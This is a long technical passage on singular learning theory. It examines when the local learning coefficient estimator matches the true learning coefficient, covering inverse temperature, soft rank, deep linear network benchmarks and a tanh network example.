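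The size of the estimation sample limits how small a difference in loss the estimator can detect. Under Watanabe's assumption of relatively finite variance, the average of n log-likelihood ratios has a random error of about √(ε/n), where ε is the excess loss. This error is smaller than ε once n exceeds roughly 1/ε. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a technical post on the limits of singular learning theory, credits Watanabe with a result of this kind that holds up to logarithmic factors. Setting nβ far above n is therefore useless, because the sampler would respond to differences in loss that are only sampling noise. At nβ = 10 or 30, a few thousand texts keep the estimator well within this limit.

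### Where the training data matters

Training data affects how close a checkpoint is to a minimum. For linear regression we can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose we fit d coefficients to N training observations by least squares, and then estimate the LLC at the fitted coefficients, using a very large fresh sample and almost no localization. The sampled coefficients have an average excess loss of d/(2nβ). The estimator subtracts the loss at the fitted coefficients, which is itself above the minimum by an average of d/(2(N − d − 1)). Multiplying the difference by nβ gives an expected estimate of

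λ̂ = (d/2) · (1 − nβ/(N − d − 1)).

The correct value is d/2. With a million coefficients, only two million observations and nβ = 30, the error is 0.003%. The error becomes serious only if nβ is comparable to N − d. A language model is usually further from a minimum than a least-squares fit, because developers stop training while the loss is still falling.

The size of the training set also matters for any claim about which solution learning prefers. In Watanabe's free energy expansion, n is the amount of data the learner has. Predicting which of two solutions a Bayesian learner would favour after a billion samples requires knowing the shape of the loss at excess losses down to about a billionth. An estimate at nβ = 10 provides this only if the volume law holds all the way from the excess losses it samples down to that level. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ also influences which solutions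 stochastic gradient descent prefers, but Watanabe's theorem does not cover stochastic gradient descent.

### How large does nβ have to be?

The part of the objection that still holds is about nβ. The estimate equals λ only if nβ is large enough that the volume law holds at the excess losses the sampler reaches. *Learning zero* similarly argues that λ̂ is a well-grounded measure of degeneracy at a finite scale, but that this scale is not usually fine enough to reveal the exponent of a singularity.

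Rearranging the estimator's formula gives that scale as the sampled parameters' average excess loss, λ̂/(nβ). If the loss is an average per token, an estimate of 80 at nβ = 10 means that the samples are on average 8 nats per token worse than the checkpoint. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Samples 8 nats worse than the checkpoint would therefore have lost most of what the model learned, and their loss would be little evidence about the checkpoint's immediate surroundings.

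The number of parameters matters again here because a larger λ requires a larger nβ. Suppose the data constrained every direction of a trillion-parameter model, so that λ was 500 billion. Keeping the average excess loss at 0.1 nats would require an nβ of 5 trillion. At Watanabe's β = 1/log n, the estimation sample would need about 165 trillion data points, several times the 45 trillion training tokens of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If the data constrain a thousandth as many directions, the required nβ is a thousand times smaller.

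### The estimate for a quadratic loss

For a loss that is exactly quadratic around the checkpoint, we can calculate λ̂ at any nβ. Let u_i be the displacement from w* along direction i and μ_i the curvature in that direction, so that the excess loss is ½ Σ μ_i u_i². Write τ for nβ, and write the localization as a radius r, with γ = 1/r². The sampled density is then proportional to

exp(−½ Σ (τμ_i + 1/r²) u_i²).

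This is a separate Gaussian in each direction, with variance 1/(τμ_i + 1/r²), or r²/(1 + τr²μ_i). The average excess loss is half the sum of each curvature times its variance. Multiplying by τ gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ τr²μ_i / (1 + τr²μ_i).

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses this formula and identifies it as half the effective number of well-determined parameters from MacKay's 1992 paper on Bayesian methods.

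The sum is a soft rank. The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every nonzero eigenvalue fully, however small. The soft rank weights each direction by how its curvature compares with a threshold of 1/(τr²), which equals γ/nβ. A direction with 100 times the threshold curvature adds 0.495 to λ̂, one at the threshold adds 0.25, and one at a hundredth of the threshold adds 0.005. Raising nβ lowers the threshold, so more directions count.

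The settings for Pythia 6.9B, nβ = 10 and γ = 300, put the threshold at a curvature of 30. A direction of curvature 1 adds only 0.016 to the estimate. Chen and Murfet could not find measured curvatures for large transformers, so they cite an image classifier with 270,000 parameters, whose largest curvature was about 150. A direction with that curvature would add 0.42. Ji and colleagues have since measured the curvatures in Pythia-1B.

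If every curvature is far below the threshold, the formula reduces to λ̂ ≈ ½τr² Σ μ_i. The estimate is then proportional to the total curvature and is not a count of directions. Doubling nβ doubles the estimate.

### Power-law curvatures and the plateau

Let the curvatures follow a power law, μ_i = i^(−a), with a greater than 1. Direction i passes the threshold when i is below (τr²)^(1/a), so the number of directions that count grows as a power of nβ. For example, take a model with a million parameters, a = 2 and r = 1. Its curvatures run from 1 down to 10⁻¹², all are positive, and λ is therefore exactly 500,000. Perfect sampling would give these estimates:

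| nβ | λ̂ | Share of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10² | 7.6 | 0.002% |
| 10⁴ | 78 | 0.02% |
| 10⁶ | 785 | 0.2% |
| 10⁸ | 7,800 | 1.6% |
| 10¹⁰ | 73,600 | 15% |
| 10¹² | 393,000 | 79% |
| 10¹⁴ | 498,000 | 99.7% |

The estimate grows nearly tenfold with every hundredfold increase in nβ, up to an nβ of about 10¹⁰. It levels off only once the threshold falls below the smallest curvature. No value in the first four rows is within a factor of 60 of λ, although the model is regular and the sampler makes no errors. A single measurement at nβ = 10⁴ would not reveal the problem.

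Repeating the measurement at several temperatures tests whether λ̂ has reached λ. If it has, λ̂ must stay constant as nβ increases further, forming a plateau. The documentation of *devinterp*, a software package from the research group Timaeus, describes a tool for this check. By default, the tool repeats the estimate at eight step sizes and eight values of β, and it can plot a known λ as a horizontal plane for comparison. Varying the step size helps separate sampler errors from real dependence on temperature. In 2025 Chen and Murfet wrote that studies of transformers had not yet examined the effect of β well, beyond choosing a setting for it. Without a plateau, a report of λ̂ should include nβ and γ, and even which of two checkpoints has the higher λ̂ can depend on those settings.

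A plateau is necessary but not sufficient to show that λ̂ has converged to the true λ. In the earlier model with 1,000 parameters, half with curvature 1 and half with 10⁻⁸, the estimate at r = 1 moves only from 247.5 to 252.5 between nβ = 100 and nβ = 1,000,000. The true λ is 500, and λ̂ comes close to it only when nβ is well above 10⁸. The first plateau is still informative, because the volume does shrink with an exponent of about 250 over the corresponding range of tolerances. But the experiment cannot show whether the exponent changes at finer tolerances than it covered.

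### The estimate as a thermodynamic quantity

λ̂ has a definite meaning even where there is no plateau. Let K(w) be the excess loss and φ_r the Gaussian that localizes the samples, and define a free energy at inverse temperature τ by

F(τ) = −log ∫ exp(−τK(w)) φ_r(w) dw.

The derivative of F with respect to τ is the average of K over the sampled distribution. Since λ̂ is τ times that average, it equals the derivative of F with respect to log τ, which is the rate at which the free energy grows with log nβ at the chosen temperature. This holds for any loss, singular or not, for which the integrals converge. For the quadratic loss, F is ½ Σ log(1 + τr²μ_i), and its derivative with respect to log τ is the soft rank. Integrating λ̂ over a range of log nβ gives the change in free energy over that range, so a sweep over temperatures is useful even if it shows no plateau.

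The comparison with physics goes back well before the LLC estimator. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, treat the number of samples N as an inverse temperature and the expected loss on a new observation as an average energy U. They then define a learning capacity, the counterpart of heat capacity in physics, as

C = −N² · dU/dN.

For a regular model with many samples, C is half the number of parameters. This matches the equipartition theorem, in which each quadratic degree of freedom has the same amount of thermal energy. For a singular model, C tends to Watanabe's learning coefficient.

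At finite N, the learning capacity C and λ̂ are different quantities. LaMont and Wiggins show that, for a Gaussian model with a Gaussian prior, each direction contributes ½ · (x/(1 + x))² to C, where x corresponds to τr²μ_i. In the soft rank, the fraction is not squared. For the same loss and localization, the heat capacity is λ̂ minus the derivative of λ̂ with respect to log nβ, so the two are equal only where λ̂ is flat. In the power-law example, where λ̂ grows as the square root of nβ, the heat capacity is only about half of λ̂. Calling the estimate a heat capacity is therefore accurate only on a plateau.

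Two of their examples show how the learning capacity depends on the scale. One is a three-parameter model of a mixture of two chemical species that decay at different rates. At N = 100, the capacity is 1.5 when the mixture contains equal amounts of both species, but only 0.61 when one species is absent, because the data then contain almost no information about that species' decay rate. In the other example, the unknown means must be whole numbers. Each mean contributes ½ to the capacity until there are enough data to tell neighbouring whole numbers apart, and then contributes nothing, so a plateau in the capacity can end in a fall as well as a rise.

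In LaMont and Wiggins' definition, N is the number of observations the learner has, so measuring C directly means retraining with different amounts of data. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari did this for several kinds of network in *Learning Capacity* (2023). For each of roughly 15 training-set sizes, they trained 100 models on resampled data and recorded the average test loss, then derived C from the slope of the fitted curve. For a network with 298,542 weights trained on small colour photographs, the capacity was about 5,800, or 1.9% of the number of weights. Results for smaller networks were much less certain, for example 231 ± 204 for a network with 43,746 weights. The capacity typically levelled off at both very small and very large training-set sizes.

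The learning capacity that Chen and colleagues define does depend on the amount of training data, and it describes a whole procedure of training and testing, while λ̂ describes one fixed set of parameters. But both involve the same kind of threshold. Chen and colleagues relate the learning capacity to the number of curvatures above ε/(2(N − 1)), where ε is the strength of a Gaussian prior. This count is a version of the soft rank with a sharp cutoff and with N in place of nβ.

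### Why researchers use a small nβ

Watanabe's rule, β = 1/log n, gives an nβ of about 72,000 for a million samples, 30 for about 150, and 10 for about 36. The theorem behind the rule is about the limit in which nβ goes to infinity. Chen and Murfet describe estimates at other temperatures as valid because the theorem allows constant multiples of that β. But if an experimenter fixes nβ at 10, a larger estimation sample makes L_n a better approximation to the population loss without bringing λ̂ closer to λ.

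The step size explains why the sampler behaves better at small nβ. In a direction with curvature μ, each SGLD step moves the parameters back towards w* by a fraction (η/2)(nβμ + γ) of their displacement, where η is the step size. If that fraction is above 2 in the steepest direction, the chain overshoots further each time and diverges, so a larger nβ requires a smaller η. In flat directions only γ pulls the parameters back, and a smaller η makes the chain settle more slowly, so the number of steps needed grows in proportion to (nβμ_max + γ)/γ, where μ_max is the largest curvature. With μ_max = 150 and γ = 300, this ratio is 6 at nβ = 10 and about 36,000 at nβ = 72,000. SGLD also multiplies the random error in the minibatch gradient by nβ.

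Small values don't guarantee that the chain has settled. Chen and Murfet list chains of length 100 for Pythia 6.9B, with step sizes of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. Ignoring minibatch noise, the variance in a flat direction would reach 95% of its final value after 100 steps of the larger size, but only 26% with the smaller. In the second case, λ̂ would also depend on the length of the chain. An earlier version of the DevInterp documentation described LLC estimation as "currently more of an art than a science." There is no general convergence theorem, and *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for local samplers, reviews negative results suggesting that SGLD is unlikely to converge globally in degenerate loss landscapes.

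### Negative estimates

A small nβ also makes it hard to see that most checkpoints are not minima. If the chain settles in a region where the loss is lower than at the checkpoint by δ, the estimate λ̂ falls by nβ · δ. For δ = 0.001 nats, that is 72 at nβ = 72,000 but only 0.01 at nβ = 10. When the checkpoint is not a minimum, λ̂ eventually becomes more and more negative as nβ rises, rather than approaching a limit.

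Localization limits how far downhill the chain can go. In a direction with slope g and no curvature, the samples centre on a point nβ · g/γ downhill of the checkpoint, which changes λ̂ by −(nβ)²g²/γ. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a slope of 1 subtracts 1/3 from λ̂ and a slope of 10 subtracts about 33. A direction with negative curvature −μ subtracts ½ · nβμ/(γ − nβμ) if nβμ is below γ. If nβμ is above γ, localization cannot keep the chain near the checkpoint. Positive terms can outweigh these negative ones, so a positive λ̂ does not prove that the checkpoint is near a minimum.

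Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ to avoid negative estimates, though shorter chains may explore too little. Because a large γ outweighs the loss, they recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 in troublesome cases, far below the 300 used for Pythia 6.9B. In their image classifier experiments, they removed negative and divergent runs by hand and report that these were too rare to change the curves.

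Chen and Murfet offer a possible explanation for why estimates at ordinary checkpoints are so often sensible. They break the distribution of text into patterns of different strengths, which they call modes. A common pair of tokens is a strong mode, and a rare pair is a weak one. Under certain assumptions, they prove a bound on how much removing the weak modes from the data can change λ̂. The estimator may therefore be measuring a simplified loss, and a checkpoint that has learned the strong modes could be close to a minimum of that loss. In this account, nβ determines which patterns affect the measurement, and raising it brings in rarer ones. They consider this explanation more plausible than assuming the checkpoint minimizes the full loss, but they have not proved it.

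The theorem requires nβ times the largest curvature to be less than γ, which limits what it can explain because every direction is then below the threshold of the soft rank. For a quadratic loss, each direction then adds less than 0.25 to λ̂, and the estimate is closer to a measure of total curvature than to a count of constrained directions.

Ji and colleagues remove the problem by replacing the loss on actual text with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the perturbed model. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum and no estimate can be negative. The resulting estimate describes how far the parameters can move before the model's own predictions change, whether or not those predictions are correct. It matches the LLC of the original loss if the model's predictions are the true distribution,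 but need not for a model that is still learning.

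## Does the estimator return the right value in linear networks?

To check λ̂ directly, we need a network whose λ is known exactly. Deep linear networks are the main example. Such a network multiplies its input x by several matrices in turn, giving W_N ··· W₂W₁x, with no nonlinear step between them. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its parameters are redundant, because replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂P⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix P. The network is therefore a singular model, unless it has only one matrix, in which case it is regular.

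### Aoyagi's formula

Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for λ in these networks in 2024. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) restates it and extends it to networks with bias terms, which add half the number of outputs to λ. The formula assumes that the data come from a linear map of rank r that the network can represent exactly. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, the factors by which the map stretches its input along perpendicular directions.

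Let the layers have widths H₀, …, H_N, counting the input and output, and let Δ_j = H_j − r. The formula uses only the layers with the smallest Δ_j. If there are ℓ + 1 of them and their Δ_j add up to S, then S must be at least ℓΔ_j for every layer in the group and less than ℓΔ_j for every layer outside it. Then

λ = ½(r(H₀ + H_N) − r²) + S²/(4ℓ) − ¼ Σ Δ_j² + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),

where the sum runs over the group and a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1). This is the lowest λ of any zero-loss setting of the parameters.

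The smallest interesting case has two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs. Its four parameters form two vectors u and v, and the network computes the matrix uvᵀ. If the target is the zero matrix and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the loss is ½|u|²|v|². Where |u| and |v| are at most 1, the volume of parameters with loss below ε is π² · 2ε · (1 + log(1/2ε)), so λ = 1 and m = 2. Now suppose the target has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Near u = v = (1, 0), write u = (1 + a₁, a₂) and v = (1 + b₁, b₂). To leading order, the errors in the product are a₁ + b₁, a₂ and b₂, and the loss is half the sum of their squares, so λ = 3/2. Aoyagi's formula gives the same answers, and d/2 is 2 in both cases.

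If every layer has the same width h, the formula simplifies to

λ = rh − r²/2 + (N + 1)(h − r)²/(4N),

plus a correction of at most N/16. The first two terms are half the number of values needed to specify a rank-r matrix. The third is the cost of keeping the rest of the product at zero. Each of those (h − r)² entries costs 1/2 with one matrix, 3/8 with two and close to 1/4 with very many. For ten matrices of width 1,000 and a target of rank 100, λ is 317,750, while d/2 is 5 million. An estimator that merely counted parameters would be wrong by a factor of 16.

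### The test at 100 million parameters

In 2024, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* compared λ̂ with Aoyagi's formula in networks of 2 to 40 layers. For each network, Furman and Lau drew the number of layers and the widths at random and filled the matrices with Gaussian numbers. They reduced a matrix to a random lower rank with probability one half. They drew inputs uniformly between −10 and 10 and used the network's own outputs, without noise, as the targets. The starting parameters were therefore an exact minimum of both the empirical and the population loss.

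| Approximate d | Widths | Data points n | n/d | SGLD step size | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 1 million | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 99 |
| 10 million | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 93 |
| 100 million | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 54 |

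The inverse temperature followed Watanabe's rule, so nβ was about 72,000 in the four larger classes. The localization γ was 1. Chains ran for 10,000 steps in the two smallest classes and 50,000 in the others, and the estimate used only the last tenth of each chain.

The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range of sizes. They stayed accurate when Furman and Lau trained a network by gradient descent and measured the coefficient at the trained parameters. So a large d does not by itself make the estimator inaccurate, even with one data point per hundred parameters.

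That ratio makes data look scarcer in the test than it was. The loss depends on the parameters only through the product matrix, so the empirical loss is that of a linear regression with at most 3,000 inputs. A million data points give at least 333 per input. In the earlier regression example, 300 observations per coefficient kept the sampled curvatures within about 12% of their true value. The test therefore had a very large number of parameters but also plenty of data about the function they compute.

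Some chains diverged. Furman and Lau chose one step size for each size class, but the geometry varied between networks of the same class, and a diagnostic of numerical error showed a tail of unstable runs. The largest class has fewer runs partly because computing resources were limited. The known answers also helped shape the method. Furman and Lau say that having theoretical values gave them strong feedback on the experimental procedure. Their advice on step sizes and chain lengths draws on that experience, but a researcher working on a transformer has no such feedback.

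Another limitation is that Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all optimal parameters, while the experiment measured λ̂ at randomly chosen ones, whose own λ could be higher. Furman and Lau expected the two values of λ to be close but did not know whether they were.

The paper also reports two smaller experiments on other properties. In the first, networks were trained to reproduce a 5 × 5 diagonal matrix with entries from 10 to 50. Training stalled near saddle points where the network had learned one, then two, then more of the entries, and λ̂ rose each time the loss dropped. λ̂ was estimated with the network's current outputs in place of the training targets, so that each checkpoint was an exact minimum. In the second, two layers of a small ReLU network were rescaled over eight orders of magnitude without changing its function, and λ̂ stayed constant. This required different step sizes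 for different groups of parameters, set by hand.

### Later calibration

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland benchmark the estimator at points where the true λ is known. Their benchmark builds on *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024), which describes the set of optimal parameters in enough detail to give λ at any point in it. The benchmark includes "special" points, where λ is lowest, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. It includes "generic" points, which are usually less degenerate, only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation is too slow for larger ones.

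They compared five samplers, again with a million data points, β = 1/log n and γ = 1. Each could reach an average error of zero at some step size. But in networks of 10 million parameters, a significant fraction of the plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Every sampler was biased in at least one setting. In the small networks, SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic points but too low at special ones, while the two adaptive samplers' estimates were systematically too high at generic points.

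Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often two estimates were in the same order as the true values. The adaptive samplers did better here too, and began to order networks correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. A chain that has not spread out fully can thus give estimates that are too low but in the right order.

Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, found much larger errors in much smaller models. Their algorithm computes λ exactly for two-parameter models whose loss behaves like a polynomial. They applied it to networks that use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer and raise each value to a fixed power between layers. These are the results for squaring, at the point where both parameters are zero:

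| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every estimate was too low, including those for the third and fourth powers. All the estimates used the same settings, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that SGLD is sensitive to these. The chains were probably too short. After 10,000 steps of size 10⁻⁵ with γ = 1, a flat direction has reached only about 10% of its final variance, and these losses are very flat near zero. The ten different values of λ form 45 pairs, and the estimates ordered 42 of them correctly. In one of the exceptions, the estimate was 0.081 for a network with λ = 0.188 and 0.093 for one with λ = 0.150.

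*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives λ for two-layer networks that square their hidden values and are trained to add whole numbers modulo a prime p. For k hidden units, the formula for a typical solution is λ = k(3p − 1)/2. Each hidden unit has 3p weights, but one direction does not count because scaling the unit's input weights up and its output weights down to compensate leaves the network's output unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the final λ̂ grew linearly with both k and p, as the formula predicts.

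This is weak evidence that λ̂ has the right value. Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30 and interpret their absolute values only "up to an estimator-dependent scale." The prediction is also almost the same as half the number of parameters, 3pk/2, which grows linearly with k and p too. For p = 53 and k = 1,024, the two differ by 0.6%. At that size the formula also overcounts. It counts 161,792 independent directions, but the network has only 148,877 outputs, 53 for each of 53² possible inputs, so some of those directions cannot affect the loss.

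In *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao tests the theory without a sampler, using linear models whose free energy has a closed form. In these models, the BIC penalty is too large by (d/2 − λ) log n, as Watanabe's expansion implies.

### Why these networks are a favourable case

The linear tests work partly because the targets' singular values are either exactly zero or well above it. *From Global to Local* constructs the targets by taking matrices that contain only zeros and ones and multiplying them by random invertible matrices that cancel between neighbouring layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland keep the singular values of these invertible matrices between 0.61 and 1.65, so every nonzero singular value of the product of all the layers lies between 0.37 and 2.72.

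The singular values of Furman and Lau's targets are more spread out, because the targets are products of many Gaussian matrices. Still, the largest singular value of a large Gaussian matrix twice as long as it is wide is only about six times the smallest, and reducing the rank sets some singular values to exactly zero.

The four-parameter network shows why a gap matters. If the 1 in its target is replaced with a small number s, λ is 3/2 for any s above zero and 1 at s = 0. For s = 0.01 and γ = 1, perfect sampling would give a λ̂ of about 0.8 at nβ = 100, 1.1 at nβ = 10,000 and 1.5 at nβ = 1,000,000. The change happens around nβ = 1/s². Well below that, the target is effectively indistinguishable from zero, so λ̂ is close to the coefficient for s = 0. (It is 0.8 rather than 1 because of the logarithm in the volume law.) This problem does not arise when no singular values are near the limit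 of resolution.

A gap also makes the sampler's settings matter less. In Furman and Lau's largest networks, the sampler took 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the variance along a flat direction reached only 0.1% of what γ = 1 allows. The length of the chain, not γ, kept the samples near their starting point. Directions with curvature above about 0.05 still had time to settle. If every other direction is exactly flat, exploring those directions incompletely does not bias the estimate.

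The estimator's accuracy also depends on the inverse temperature. With the Pythia 6.9B settings (nβ = 10), the soft-rank threshold is a curvature of 30. In a two-layer linear network with balanced factors and inputs of variance 1, a direction's curvature is the sum of two of the target's singular values. If the singular values are near 1, the curvature is at most about 2, and λ̂ would fall far below λ despite the gap. The agreement at nβ = 72,000 is therefore no evidence that estimates at nβ = 10 are accurate.

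Linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their λ is always half the local codimension, which is d minus the dimension of the set of optimal parameters. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ, as with the loss w⁴. The two-parameter networks above have codimension 2 but λ as low as 0.024. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that extrapolations from linear networks must account for this.

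### A target without a gap

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob considers a two-layer linear network whose target is a weight matrix from a real neural network, with no gap in its singular values. Vaintrob uses a power law for the bulk of these values, s_i = i^(−α), with α about 0.3 to 0.5. Most of the values are small, but Vaintrob argues that setting those beyond a cutoff to zero and applying the formula for a low-rank target gives the wrong free energy, even to first order, for any cutoff and any amount of data. The post leaves out the calculation.

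We can check part of this with two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices and α = 0.4. The singular values fall from 1 to 0.063, and neighbouring values are almost equal except at the very top, so any useful cutoff has values just above and just below it. Cutting at rank 100 discards 47% of the target's squared size. With inputs and noise of variance 1, that raises the loss by 3.7 per sample, or 3.7 million over a million samples. The λ log n term for the rank-100 target is 5.5 million at that sample size, so the discarded values are too large by comparison to treat as zero. Cutting at rank 900 adds only 0.2 million to the total loss, but λ is then 498,750, almost the same as the full matrix's 500,000, so the low-rank approximation no longer simplifies anything.

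This supports Vaintrob's claim that a low-rank singularity does not explain such a matrix. The coefficient is less sensitive to the cutoff than the free energy is. λ ranges from 375,000 at rank zero to 500,000 at full rank, so the wrong cutoff misstates it by at most a quarter. This bound does not apply to the error of λ̂, which at a finite temperature also includes the loss from singular values that the sampler has not resolved.

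By a rough estimate, the nβ that the theory needs in this example grows as a power of the width, so the example does not support the stronger worry that the theory needs exponentially many samples. The target has full rank, so the theorem predicts λ = 500,000, which holds only once nβ is large enough. Vaintrob requires n to be much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value. The requirement is stricter in a large matrix, because small random movements in all h² entries of the product can together hide singular values up to about √(h/nβ). So nβ has to be well above h/s², which is h^(1+2α) for the power law. For h = 1,000, that is about 63,000 at α = 0.3, 250,000 at α = 0.4 and a million at α = 0.5. These values are at most comparable to the number of entries in the matrix.

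Vaintrob mentions that the argument could fail if the part of the spectrum that does not follow a power law matters most, or if factorizing one weight matrix is a poor model of learning in general. The second is a serious possibility because the singular values of a transformer's weight matrix are not the curvatures of its loss, and a nonlinear network could have a gap in one and not in the other. The success in linear networks therefore carries over to transformers only if the transformers' curvatures have a similar gap, which has to be measured.

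## How much data would a small nonlinear network need to reach the limit?

In linear networks, λ̂ can reach its theoretical value with a million data points. Vaintrob argues that a small nonlinear network may need more data than could ever exist. The argument is in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a 2026 post about a network with one input, 128 hidden units and one output:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x).

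It has 256 parameters. The inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct output is always zero.

The example favours the theory in most ways. The network can represent the target exactly, tanh is analytic, and mathematicians understand the singularity well. Vaintrob accepts that singularities explain λ̂ in some linear and shallow quadratic networks with very symmetric tasks, and in models with up to about 20 parameters. The example therefore uses more parameters than that and a non-polynomial activation function.

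### Splitting the loss into modes

The population loss here is the average of f(x)². To see which features of f matter at a given sample size, Vaintrob writes f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, f(x) = Σ c_k h_k(x), where h_k has degree k. For example, h₁ = x and h₃ = (x³ − 3x)/√6. Under the Gaussian, the average of h_k² is 1 and the average product of two different Hermite polynomials is 0, so the loss is Σ c_k². Each k is a separate mode of the function. Only odd k occur because tanh is odd.

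For input weights b between −1 and 1, the squared coefficients c_k² fall roughly like exp(−π√k). The rate depends on the distance from the real line to the nearest point where tanh becomes infinite, iπ/2. Larger input weights bring that point closer and make high modes stronger. Zhang (2025) gives a related formula in lecture slides, in which the amplitude of a tanh unit at frequency k falls like exp(−πk/(2w)) for input weight w.

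In the sampled distribution, mode k contributes n·c_k² to the exponent. (Vaintrob computes the population loss by numerical integration, so n is strictly the inverse temperature, but resolving the same differences from data would take about n samples.) If n·c_k² is far below 1, the mode has almost no effect on which parameters the sampler visits. A mode that does have an effect adds at most 1/2 to λ̂, as a single squared term does. Half the number of modes that matter is therefore a ceiling on λ̂. Ignoring constant factors, this gives:

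| Highest mode k | Sample size at which it starts to matter | Odd modes up to k | Ceiling on λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 12,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 6.6 million | 13 | 6.5 |
| 49 | 3.6 billion | 25 | 12.5 |
| 81 | 1.9 trillion | 41 | 20.5 |
| 255 | 6 × 10²¹ | 128 | 64 |

In general, the modes that matter are the odd ones below (log n/π)², so the ceiling is about (log n)²/(4π²). Vaintrob says a more careful version of this bound is easy to prove.

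Vaintrob also conjectures that λ̂ grows in proportion to (log n)² until it reaches λ. The free energy would then grow like (log n)³, instead of like λ log n as in Watanabe's expansion. In a sampling experiment at a series of inverse temperatures, λ̂ grew roughly as the square of the logarithm, but Vaintrob warns that sampling at low temperatures is notoriously finicky and that the measurement could be flawed. Extrapolating the curve to a limiting value of 64, Vaintrob concludes that the singular structure appears only at data sizes "larger than the size of the visible universe."

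The slow growth resembles that in the earlier example with power-law curvatures, but here it comes from higher-order terms of very different sizes. Every second derivative of this loss is exactly zero where all the weights are zero, so a count of curvatures there would give 0 at any temperature.

### The limit is 5.65, not 64

If every output weight a is zero, the network computes the zero function whatever its input weights are. That leaves 128 directions in which the loss can rise, each contributing at most 1/2, which gives Vaintrob's value of 64. The post claimed that the extra degeneracy where the input weights are also zero was too weak to lower this value.

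In the comments, Benjamin Gerraty, a PhD candidate at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, pointed out that the true value is much lower. Watanabe made the same point by email, and Vaintrob accepted the correction. For a network with H hidden units, one input and one output, Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes the exact value

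λ = (H + ⌊√H⌋² + ⌊√H⌋) / (4⌊√H⌋ + 2),

where ⌊√H⌋ is the square root of H rounded down. For H = 128 this is 260/46, or about 5.65.

The Taylor series of tanh shows why λ is so small. It contains only odd powers, so f is zero everywhere if and only if the sums Σ a_h b_h, Σ a_h b_h³, Σ a_h b_h⁵ and so on are all zero. Making every b slightly smaller barely changes the first sum but greatly reduces those with high powers. The network can therefore approximately satisfy most of the conditions without carefully chosen output weights.

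Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, expresses the trade-off as a count of conditions. The count takes conditions in increasing order of the power of b in each, until the powers add up to the number of input weights, and includes a fraction of the last condition if needed. With one input and one output, there is one condition for each of the powers 1, 3, 5 and so on. For 128 input weights, the first eleven powers add up to 121, and the remaining 7 covers 7/23 of the next condition, so the count is 11.30. The formula gives half this count, 5.65. In general it is only an upper bound on λ, but for networks with one input it agrees with the known exact values.

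The LLC is exactly 64 at any setting where the output weights are zero and the input weights are all nonzero and differ in absolute value. The 128 hidden units compute linearly independent functions there, so the loss is quadratic in the output weights to leading order. The value 5.65 is the LLC at the point where all the weights are zero, which dominates the posterior in the limit because it is the most degenerate. The correction therefore helps the theory less if a sampler stays close to a typical zero-loss setting. The LLC there is still 64, and the table implies that reaching it takes at least 10²¹ samples.

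### What the correction changes

If λ̂ grows as (log n)², the log n at which it reaches λ is proportional to √λ. For the posterior as a whole, correcting λ from 64 to 5.65 therefore divides that log n by √(64/5.65), or about 3.4. The figures below are our own calculation, not Vaintrob's, and assume that λ̂ follows its ceiling of (log n)²/(4π²), the most favourable case for the theory.

| Hidden units H | H/2 | Samples needed to reach H/2 | Exact λ | Samples needed to reach λ |
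|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 5 × 10⁷ | 2 | 7,000 |
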